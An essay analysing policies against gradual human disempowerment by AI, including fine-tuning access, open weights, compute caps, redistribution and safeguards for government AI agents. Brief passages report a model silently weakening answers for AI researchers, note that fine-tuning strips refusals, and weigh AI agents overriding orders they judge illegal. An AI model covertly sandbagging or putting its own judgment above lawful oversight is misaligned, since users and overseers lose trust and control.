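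Beckstead points out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. Beckstead's other example is the keyboard layout, which could easily have been different but became hard to change once many people had learned it. AI interfaces may well be like keyboards, while AI that needs no human help looks more like the light bulb, since many rich companies want it. Laine could therefore be right about interfaces, and Greenblatt could also be right that better ones would hardly delay full automation.

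### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Drago and Laine cited Cursor, then the fastest-growing AI start-up, as a sign that AI tools that complement people could succeed. Cursor sold a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge. Greenblatt wrote that Cursor was not a positive development for concerns about disempowerment. Cursor's growth fits both views, because programmers liked the tool and its success strengthened the case for investing in AI that writes code. Laine also found people and AI surprisingly complementary at intellectual work, but was judging the models of mid-2025.

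One of the 2026 experiments on AI representatives points towards substitution. In the chip-trading game of *Choose Your Agent*, only the AI delegate raised total gains significantly, so human judgement seems to have reduced the value of the AI's help. But the game gave players no local knowledge to contribute, so it barely tests Hayek's point.

Companies may have their own reasons to keep human workers. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, argue that ordinary cost-benefit calculations miss four long-term losses: unwritten knowledge, the ability to cope when systems fail, the freedom to restore human oversight cheaply if regulators later demand it, and public trust. Their procedure for deciding which jobs to hand to AI first checks whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores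 each kind of loss from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more stops full automation.

For instance, an adviser in a bank branch scores about 0.90 on loss of trust, so AI would assist and the adviser would still decide. A loan-approval job in the United Kingdom scores about 0.85 on regulatory exposure, so AI would do the work and a person would supervise it. To catch the gradual build-up of individually sensible decisions to automate, the procedure also issues a warning when automated tasks take up at least 80% of a process's time, unless a regulator requires a person to be involved at some stage.

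Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tested the procedure on simplified job profiles, using weights that the lab's own experts chose. Their results show how such a rule would sort jobs, but not how many employers would adopt it. Standard cost–benefit analysis would have automated all the jobs in their examples, which is consistent with Greenblatt's view of the incentives. The procedure keeps people in jobs where customers expect a human or regulators require one. If those expectations matter more than technical skill, consumer habits and oversight rules may do more than better software to prolong human work.

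A better test would give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If the advantage of people with AI over AI alone lasted longer in fields with tools designed for people, that would support Douglas. If it disappeared equally fast everywhere, Greenblatt's objection would be much stronger. The benchmarks Douglas proposes could provide these measurements. Researchers would also need to know how much of the money and technique from human-centred tools ends up in autonomous agents. Even if the advantage lasted longer, it would help little unless people used the time to secure property, rights or a say in how AI develops, and none of the evidence above is relevant to whether they would.

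Research on how AI affects its users is easier to defend. It does little to speed up general capability, and companies have less reason to pay for it than for a better coding assistant. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, is an existing example. Greenblatt also found this reason for complementarity work weak, but his points about market incentives and faster AI progress barely apply to this research.

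### Differential development

Some measures are partly targeted and partly broad. Differential development, which means advancing selected technologies ahead of others, targets particular technologies but leaves open who will use them and for what. Tomasik supports an intellectual version, in which understanding of ethical and social questions advances faster than purely technical knowledge, so that people do not gain great power before they have institutions to restrain it.

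This approach can work even if every technology involved is inevitable. Suppose AI systems that can run a company without staff will arrive in five years, and reliable tools for auditing such companies will arrive in seven. If extra research brought the audit tools forward to year four, shareholders and regulators could inspect the first automated companies from the start, instead of going two years without a way to check them properly.

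The benefit depends on which technology arrives first, so speeding up both by three years would gain nothing in this respect. Greenblatt makes this objection to general productivity tools. A good candidate for differential development would have to add little to AI's general ability and have few commercial backers.

Douglas was working on this question when he published his list. He expects AI to enable superhuman mediation and bargaining, proof that a system is neutral, and ways to disclose one fact without revealing others. He thinks these technologies could allow the kinds of new government that people will need to get through the arrival of highly capable AI.

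### Tools for contracts, negotiation and coordination

The hammer-factory owners in the CBS News example could use AI to reach an agreement not to replace their workers with robots. The agreement would need terms that suit all the owners, a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. AI negotiators could work through thousands of possible terms overnight. An AI auditor could check each factory's payroll and report only whether the owner was keeping the agreement, so rivals wouldn't see the factory's costs. If an owner broke the agreement, software could automatically release that owner's deposit to the others.

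The same agreement is also a cartel, because the owners would be limiting competition among themselves and people who buy hammers would pay more. Ordinary price-fixing could use the same tools. Cartels often break down because a member secretly offers discounts, and a trusted automatic auditor would make that much harder. Large AI companies could coordinate against their customers or workers in this way, so better coordination does not by itself favour ordinary people. Tools that work only when the agreement is public, or when the people it affects take part in the negotiation, would be safer to advance first.

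Bargaining also fails to protect people who have no rights to trade. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach any deal that left both sides better off. Suppose a data centre would gain 10 units from a river's water and a village would lose 6. If the village owns the water, the data centre might buy it for 8, and both sides gain 2. If the data centre owns the water, the village would have to pay more than 10 to keep it. The water is worth only 6 to the village, so it pays nothing and loses 6. The data centre gets the water either way, but the village gains only if it owned the water at the start. Douglas thinks frictionless bargaining by AI delegates would greatly weaken many, though not all, of the forces behind catastrophic risk.

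Greenblatt likes these tools but thinks they are tricky to advance now, and he doesn't explain why. The technology may be becoming less of an obstacle. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, pairs of the best models never made a deal that lost money for either side. Trust and adoption look like bigger problems, since a government is unlikely to let new software settle a water dispute just because it did well in a laboratory test.

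Laine takes that as a reason to start early. He argues that governments and other serious institutions are more likely to adopt a coordination method that has already been tried at scale, and that otherwise they may adopt nothing before it is too late. Trials can be valuable even when the results disappoint. The AI agents on the debating website Habermolt produced opinions that were too alike, and it is much better to discover that fault on a small website than in a national consultation.

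Other measures may also depend on coordination tools. One of Greenblatt's commenters predicts that AI representatives loyal only to their own users would create coordination problems severe enough to lead to war, unless society had a way of reaching consensus at least as good as today's. Another thinks the main difficulty with banning or pausing AI development is getting companies and countries to agree, and that the most likely good solution would involve AI that helps people coordinate. If either commenter is right, Greenblatt's ranking undervalues coordination tools, because they would make measures that he or others already support more valuable.

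His point about market incentives still applies to part of this work. Large companies will pay for software that negotiates supply contracts, so developers will build it without help from people worried about disempowerment. Unions, small towns and groups of countries negotiating a treaty are much less attractive customers. Extra effort would probably do the most good if it went into tools for them, especially auditors that both sides of a dispute would accept.

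## Achievability: mandatory model access, open weights and bans

Achievability mainly concerns p in the leverage formula, the amount by which an effort raises a measure's chance of success. Four questions help to estimate it:

1. Can engineers build what the measure requires?
2. Who loses by it, and can they block it?
3. Can anyone check that companies and governments comply?
4. Would it survive competition from those who do not take part?

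If the chance of a good answer is 90% on each of three questions and 10% on the fourth, the overall chance is about 7%. Improving the first three cannot raise it above 10%, so campaigners should usually start with the question least likely to have a good answer.

Mandatory interoperability, open weights and bans on certain kinds of AI could all keep a few companies' systems from displacing everyone else, but they face different obstacles:

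| | Mandatory interoperability | Compulsory open weights | Limits on the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically possible? | Mostly; blocking misuse is the hard part | Yes | Yes for computing power, less clearly for capability |
| Who loses? | AI companies lose control over customers | AI companies lose exclusive use of their main product | AI companies, and governments that hope to win the race |
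| Can anyone check? | Yes, with inspectors | Easily | Through chips and data centres, but less well as algorithms improve |
| Survives competition? | Probably, if companies keep releasing their best models | Doubtful unless rivals face the same rule | Only if at least the US and China both want it |

### What outsiders could change

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Most customers can influence a model only by prompting, which means writing instructions that it reads along with the user's question. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes that companies let third parties fine-tune all the weights, which means training the finished model further for their own purposes.

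For example, a pensioners' association might want a financial adviser that does not favour the AI company's business partners. The association would run the model on thousands of questions and have independent experts grade the answers. The company's interface would then calculate how each weight should change to make good answers more likely. The association could also write its own loss, the score that training reduces, and apply it token by token so that it penalises only the sentence that recommends an overpriced fund. It could attach a probe, a small component that reads the model's internal activity, and train it to flag answers that flatter the customer.

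Greenblatt suggests two ways to provide this access. The first is for each AI company to run the interfaces itself while outside inspectors check them for tampering and missing functions. The second, which he thinks may be more robust, is for companies to give their weights to several secure third parties that run the interfaces. Under the first design, a company could give outsiders a slower or subtly worse version, so inspectors would have to compare it regularly with what the company sells under its own name. The second makes this harder, but each additional party that holds the weights is another target for theft.

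Either design needs a separate layer to stop people from using a customised model to make biological weapons. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so this layer would probably have to run outside the model and check its inputs and outputs. Greenblatt wants strict limits on this kind of misuse and few other limits. Companies would meet a common misuse standard and then have to sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that give them much control over customers. At the very least, he wants the terms and the process for banning users to be transparent.

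Two disputes involving Anthropic show why the terms matter. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran by default on an Anthropic model that Windsurf had fine-tuned. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access. Later, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Anthropic silently weakened the answers of Claude Fable 5 for users it detected doing research on language models. After a backlash, Anthropic began telling users when it did this, but the model still refuses to use its latest capabilities to help AI researchers. The article accuses Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder competitors. Even if Anthropic's safety reasons were sincere, customers could not easily tell, because Anthropic also stood to gain from the limit.

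### Would companies accept it?

Greenblatt thinks companies could profit roughly as much as they do now, because every customised model would still run on weights they own. Competition would increase mainly in deciding whom a model serves. He hopes this would reduce concentration of power much as open weights would, with less commercial resistance and without the same security risks.

One reader of his post objected that closed AI concentrates power because the companies make large profits and have better models than the public. The reader argued that open source removes the first cause, but fine-tuning access removes neither. Another commenter replied that fine-tuning access could reduce profits if outsiders got enough access to compete on price, since the firms doing the fine-tuning would take some of the money. It would also let the public customise models that are too dangerous to release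 openly.

This reply weakens Greenblatt's reason for expecting companies to agree, because the measure can shift much power away from AI companies only by cutting deeply into their profits. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a tuned assistant. If the AI company may charge $95 for access to the model, the firm that did the tuning gets $5 and little power moves. If a regulator caps the access charge at $50, much more power moves, but the AI company has a strong reason to fight the rule.

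The gap between internal and public models is a harder problem. Greenblatt proposes that companies release models more often, which the objector agreed would help. But a duty to share every released model gives companies a reason to delay releases or keep their best models for their own use. The duty would therefore need a rule about models that companies use internally, which would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

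The same reader doubted that fine-tuning would help create AI representatives, because models are already trained to be helpful and most people's useful personal data fits in a prompt. Laine disagrees, and expects that aligning models to individual users will require fine-tuning or training on human feedback. The reader is probably right about personal facts, such as someone's savings and retirement plans, which are easy to include in a prompt. But the pensioners' association would need deeper access mainly to remove a bias that the company trained into the model, and a prompt is a much less reliable way to do that.

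### Phone lines, browsers and messages

Greenblatt compares his proposal to the separation of networks from services in telecoms and utilities, to the Chromium browser engine and to proposals for social media. These precedents have had mixed results.

In 1996 the United States made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals. By the end of 2004, rivals served nearly a fifth of local lines. But the established companies fought the rules in court for years, and in 2004 an appeals court struck down the most important ones. The regulator then phased out the arrangement that most of these rivals relied on. Britain's regulator had more lasting success after 2005, when BT agreed to run its local network as a separate division that treated all phone companies equally. Lines leased by rivals rose from a few hundred thousand to more than five million in about three years.

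Google voluntarily publishes the code for Chromium, and Microsoft, Brave and Opera build their own browsers on it. Brave blocks advertisements by default and Google's Chrome does not, so one engine can support products that treat users quite differently. But Google still has the most say over the engine, and its decision to drop an older type of browser extension weakened many ad blockers.

For social media, mandatory interoperability is still mostly a proposal. The European Union has a narrower rule that requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with competing services that request it. The first two to connect, in late 2025, were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket, so the rule did not give users many attractive alternatives.

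The British case is the most encouraging for Greenblatt, but it depended on a determined regulator and a division with less reason to favour its parent. AI poses a further difficulty because models fall behind within months, while copper telephone lines stay useful for decades. A company could therefore obey an access rule while offering only models that few people still want.

Lawmakers could use existing legal tools. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, apply the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI, including structural separation, open access, regulated prices and interoperability. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes a smaller step, which is to bar model providers from unfairly discriminating against dependent firms in price, speed or quality. Such a rule might have protected Windsurf, but it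 would not require providers to offer fine-tuning. It has a political advantage because many start-ups build on their competitors' models and would naturally support it.

### Fine-tuning access in 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing the fine-tuning access it has offered voluntarily. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

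The service already gave customers much shallower access than Greenblatt proposes. In the basic method described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers submit examples of correct responses and OpenAI does the training. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer noted that this worked only with versions of GPT-4.1, and that reinforcement learning worked only with o4-mini. OpenAI shut down o4-mini in October 2026 and recommended a version of GPT-5.6 instead. The developer also asked whether money spent on a tuned model would be wasted once OpenAI retired it. A legal duty to provide access would therefore have to cover the newest models and set a minimum period for keeping customised versions available.

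OpenAI's withdrawal makes a voluntary industry norm look less likely than it did when Greenblatt wrote in May 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the prospects for a law. OpenAI ran a simpler form of the service for years, so the engineering is possible, and customers who lost it might support a law to bring it back. NDIF, a research project Greenblatt cites, also gives outsiders deep access to models, though mainly to study them rather than customise them.

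### Open weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can already do everything that mandatory interoperability would permit. Greenblatt doubts that open models can compete, and thinks that forcing companies to publish very capable ones would be hard to achieve. Publishing them could also speed up AI progress beyond what society can handle and make misalignment and biological weapons harder to control.

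The doubt about competitiveness looks weaker at the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

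The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Other measures give larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some open models may therefore be better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

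Even with a lag of three or four months, open models would give people far better AI than most of them now use, but the best ones take a lot of hardware to run. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On a common index, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most people would have to rent an open model from a hosting company, but they could choose among hosts, and no single company could withdraw the model from everyone.

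The supply of open-weight models depends on the business plans of a few developers. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), an @IT article on research by the analysis firm RedMonk, reports that Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model, and Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, has moved to a closed model. Narechania and Sitaraman had already called open-source competition in AI a "false promise".

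A government ban could also cut off the supply. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive publicised a letter against restricting open models, and Google and OpenAI signed it a day after its release. By that weekend it had 235 signatories. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

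The episode matters for p because open weights have rich defenders with commercial motives, so a few more volunteers worried about disempowerment would probably change little. A law forcing every leading company to publish its weights would be a different measure, and Google and OpenAI would have good reason to oppose it. Greenblatt's low ranking is easier to defend on these grounds than on the claim that open models cannot keep up.

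### Bans and limits

A reader of Greenblatt's post was surprised that neither he nor the original essays on gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse gave much attention to banning certain kinds of AI. The reader asked whether this was because a ban seemed too hard to enforce or because such AI seemed good on balance. The complaint is fair, since Greenblatt gives reasons for ranking many measures low but does not mention bans on development.

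The reader's example was a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and more capable than people, unless its makers can show that it is safe and controllable. He would still allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties, such as a self-driving car or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His plan has four parts:

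- Companies would report the computing power that they use to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap that power, at first at 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability.
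- Regulators would issue licences in tiers, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems.

The caps rely on hardware because software is easy to copy, while only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Aguirre proposes building checks into the chips. A regulator could locate a chip by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. A chip could also stop after every fixed amount of work unless it received a new permit.

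He admits several weaknesses. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to recognise images to a given standard has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If other AI improved at that rate, developers could match a model at the cap with about a sixteenth of the computation three years later, and regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. He also expects objections about privacy. Most importantly for gradual disempowerment, he thinks a cap is unlikely to stop AI from seriously disrupting society unless the cap is quite low. AI could replace office workers without exceeding human ability. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from liability and licences, and courts and regulators would find a model's autonomy or generality harder to measure than its computing power.

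### Why would anyone agree?

As one of Greenblatt's commenters argued, powerful states could enforce a ban, so the harder task is to give each party a reason to agree to it and keep to it.

In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to race to build superhuman AI or stop. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both stop, 1 if both race and 0 if it stops alone. Racing scores one point more whatever the other country does, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both stopped. A treaty without penalties does not change these scores, so both would still race.

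Aguirre replies that the leaders have misjudged what they would gain, because such AI would absorb the power of whoever built it. If leaders came to believe this, they might value racing alone at only 2. A country whose rival had stopped would then do better to stop too, since stopping together is worth 3. But racing would still be the better choice against a rival that was racing, so each side would need proof that the other had stopped. This is why he wants the United States and China to decide independently against superintelligence before they negotiate, and why he puts so much weight on checking chips.

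Supplying the proof may be easier than changing minds. Aguirre says that the record of preventing major powers from building what they strongly want "isn't great". His more hopeful example is that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. But few generals expected such soldiers to win a war, whereas many politicians expect AI to bring military and economic power. A government can act on liability without a treaty, however, and doing so would change the incentives of companies within its borders.

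In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that political and social will was the key missing ingredient, and that producing it would probably take intense campaigning or a serious AI disaster.

### How far politics moved in 2026

In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures. A campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

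One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Texas, the Democrat who won the governorship had called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

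These results are strong evidence that a rich industry cannot always block a measure that hurts it, but weaker evidence that voters support limiting AI itself. Voters talked mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution, and someone who opposes a data centre next door may be happy to use one in another state. The bans have also done little to slow construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. Aguirre predicted this, writing that companies can usually get around a local prohibition by moving.

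National politics changed too. In 2025 Aguirre complained that AI companies opposed nearly every specific regulation, citing SB 1047, a fairly light California safety bill. By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law that would let the government block a dangerous model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the model would have to pose an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge.

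Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak compared with the FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill already before the House of Representatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, at a time when the opportunity for AI policy "feels wide open". Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, considered the draft "pretty reasonable". But Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also quotes him as saying that new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political momentum had shifted so far towards safety since the summer. Four days after the draft leaked, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part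 of it.

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. A temporary halt in one country is therefore possible. But the same administration promotes AI development and has dismissed calls to slow it down, so the suspension is not evidence that the government wants a lasting limit.

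State laws have advanced further than federal bills but require less. California's SB 53 is in force, and Illinois and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI. Between them, the three states require companies to disclose risks, report serious incidents or submit to audits. None bans a type of AI or gives outsiders the right to customise a model. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on these subjects, so a federal law could reverse some of this progress.

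Changes of this size can reorder a ranking. Suppose an access law would remove 20% of the risk and a given amount of work raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 1%. An international limit on AI would remove 60%, but the same work raises its chance by only 1 point, for an expected reduction of 0.6%. If a shift in public opinion doubled that 1 point to 2, the limit's expected reduction would be 1.2%, and it would rank above the access law. Greenblatt's ranking dates from May 2025, when nobody could have estimated such chances precisely enough to rule out a doubling.

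But a more favourable public does not always make extra work more valuable. A campaigner in a town where 80% already oppose a data centre adds almost nothing to the chance of a ban. Effort matters most where the outcome is close, and in late 2026 the contents of a federal AI law are less settled than the result of another local vote. The new mood also helps some measures more than others. Data centres are visible, noisy and blamed for higher bills, so people who want to limit computing power have obvious allies. The right to fine-tune someone else's model has no comparable public following, and its supporters would have to look first to the start-ups and developers who have lost access.

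## Neglectedness: redistribution and democratic safeguards

Redistribution and democracy have many more supporters than a right to fine-tune someone else's AI model. Political parties, unions, charities and university departments have worked on both for generations. They are therefore a good test of neglectedness, the idea that extra effort does more good where few people are already working.

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt writes that advocating redistribution and keeping democracy "seems good, but probably less leveraged to work on now". He adds that both are worth mentioning when people discuss what should happen. These remarks are consistent because speaking in favour of taxing AI profits takes almost no effort, while campaigning for it takes time that could go to other work.

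### Necessary but crowded

A measure can be essential to a good outcome and still be a poor use of an additional person's time. Suppose a good outcome requires both fair taxes on AI profits and reliable ways to audit automated companies. The taxes have a 60% chance of arriving in time and the audits 10%, so if the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 6%. Suppose also that 10,000 people work on the taxes and 20 on the audits, and that doubling the effort on either would raise its chance of arriving in time by 10 percentage points.

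If 20 newcomers join the auditors, the chance of getting both rises from 6% to 12%. If they work on taxes instead, that field grows by 0.2% and the chance rises to about 6.003%. The taxes are still indispensable, because without them the chance is zero.

The result changes if most of the 10,000 are working on something else. Perhaps only 30 of them study how to tax a company with no employees, while the rest argue about today's taxes, which fall largely on wages. The 20 newcomers would then raise the chance of getting both to about 6.7%. Auditing would still be the better choice, but the gain from tax work would be roughly 250 times larger than before. Greenblatt's verdict therefore depends on who he counts as already doing the work.

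### What each design gives people

The main forms of redistribution differ in whether they give people money, power or both:

| Design | How it works | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI income | The state taxes AI profits, AI use or automated labour | Neither directly, since the money goes to the state |
| Basic income | The state regularly pays everyone the same sum | Money |
| Personal shares in capital | Each person owns part of the companies that profit from AI | Both, if the shares carry votes |
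| Public wealth fund | The state invests on behalf of citizens and pays them the returns | Money, and power only if citizens control the managers |
| Job guarantee | The state offers paid work to anyone who wants it | Money, and some power if the state needs the work |

The last row depends on what the jobs are. Nurses on a public payroll can bargain by striking because their work is needed, but people whom the state pays to do unnecessary work have much less to bargain with.

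OpenAI proposed several of these designs in an April 2026 policy paper. On its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the ideas as exploratory and a starting point for discussion. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper suggests raising more revenue from capital gains, corporate income and sustained profits from AI, and exploring taxes on automated labour. The paper also includes safety nets that would start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). An automatic trigger could help people who lose work suddenly, because they would not have to wait for a new law, though a legislature could still repeal the trigger.

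OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would pay citizens regardless of their starting wealth. AI companies would supply part of the initial capital, but The Decoder points out that OpenAI does not explain how to finance the fund. According to ValueTheMarkets' *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% tax on the shares of leading AI firms. OpenAI would instead encourage companies to contribute shares voluntarily. If companies paid such a tax in voting shares, the government could get about half the votes. That would take power from the current owners, but ordinary citizens would gain it only if they controlled the government.

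Another Fortune article (2026) reports that many readers of the paper doubted OpenAI's motives. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company could pay dividends to the public and still keep control of its models, but a self-interested proposal can be a good one. OpenAI's motives also matter less for neglectedness than the fact that redistribution now has at least one rich and well-connected advocate inside the AI industry. A few more general advocates therefore probably add less than they would have in 2025.

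### Who can stop the payments?

The main objection to transfers is that they leave people dependent on whoever pays. Someone who lives on a basic income can't look for another government the way a worker can look for another employer. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and attributes this to the governments' need for them. A government funded by AI profits would lack that reason for restraint.

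Davidson replies that if AI systems earn significant wages, humans can easily tax that income at more than 50% and give the money to people. This is plausible while voters control the state. He also proposes making people less dependent on annual votes. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that they would then have an income without further redistribution.

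For example, a stake of $200,000 that earns 5% a year pays $10,000. A government that raises $10,000 per person each year could pay it out immediately as a basic income. If it instead invested the money and reinvested the returns, it would need about 14 years to build the stake. At a 10% return, it would need a stake of only $100,000, which would take about seven years to build. Under the safer design, voters therefore have to keep their influence for longer before they receive anything, unless the government starts with a large one-off tax.

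Kulveit makes the same objection to taxation as to property, that it leaves people more dependent on the state. Davidson agrees about people whose income comes from taxes, but says many others will own capital. That does little for people with no savings, whom redistribution is meant to help. Davidson's investment plan narrows the difference, because seizing property people already own is usually harder than cutting next year's payments, though a state that no longer fears its citizens could do either.

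The tax could also be hard to collect. Another commenter expects machine income to be about as hard to tax as corporate income, because AI systems could combine into large legal organisations and blur the line between consumption and investment. Suppose an AI-run company takes in $100 million and spends $95 million on computing power, some of which its AI systems use for their own purposes. If the company can deduct the full $95 million as a business expense, a 50% profit tax raises only $2.5 million. Davidson found this an interesting way for AI systems to avoid tax, but he still thought taxation was a good answer where they earn wages.

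In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine warn that the curse could take hold while reformers are still at work. This does not make redistribution pointless, but it suggests that a reform needs supporters who will still have some bargaining power after it passes.

### People who already live without ordinary work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews evidence on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. It concludes that purely material measures such as basic income are valuable but far from sufficient for wellbeing.

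Losing a job harms people even in a generous welfare state. A study of plant closures in Denmark found that workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. But safety nets seem to help. In another study, depression after plant closures rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, although attitudes to work also differ.

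Wellbeing depends on choice as well as income. About 70% of retirees see little change in their wellbeing when they stop work, and most of the others either recover from an initial decline or improve. But between 20% and 30% of workers feel that circumstances forced them to retire, and they fare more like the unemployed. In Germany, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and moved from a status that others look down on to one that others respect, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed.

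Many people also want to work even when they do not need the money. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, including in a study where the average prize was $7.2 million. These winners still had jobs available, but people replaced by AI may not. Other activities can provide some of the benefits of work. Older adults, for example, benefit from volunteering for as little as an hour a week.

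Job programmes can do more than replace wages. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. A randomised trial of a similar programme in the 1990s had comparable results. But those participants went back to an economy that needed workers, and the gain in earnings may not carry over to an economy that doesn't need them.

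The evidence on dependent spouses is more relevant to the question of power. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. Their income makes it possible to leave, while a citizen who depends on a single state has no comparable option, except perhaps emigration.

The Gulf states show the same weakness on a national scale. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs paid well, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities. When people protested, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression. This is the danger that critics of transfers describe, but most of these citizens had little democratic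 control to begin with, and voters who can remove a government might get a better response.

Chan and colleagues measure wellbeing more than political influence, and they leave out trials of basic income because most participants still work or need to. Based on their evidence, cash with a choice of work or civic roles looks better than cash alone. Either design is safer where people can vote out the government that pays.

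### Safeguards for a government that uses AI

Democratic safeguards give people power without giving them money, and transfers of money may not last without these safeguards. Campaign finance reform and faster courts are familiar examples. Some newer proposals address the more specific risk that governments may stop depending on human staff who can refuse orders.

Suppose an official wants to cancel benefits for members of an opposition party. A clerk might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. An AI agent might simply do it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, lists several ways to replace the lost check:

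- AI agents could refuse illegal orders or report them.
- Laws could make agencies keep AI chat logs and records of agents' actions, so that courts could inspect them later.
- Legislative committees and inspectors general could use AI to review far more government activity than their staff can read.

These measures raise practical questions that general campaigns for democracy rarely have to answer. For example, an order may look valid to an AI agent even though a court would probably strike it down. Refusing the order would mean taking over part of the judge's role, while obeying it could cause harm before any judge sees the case.

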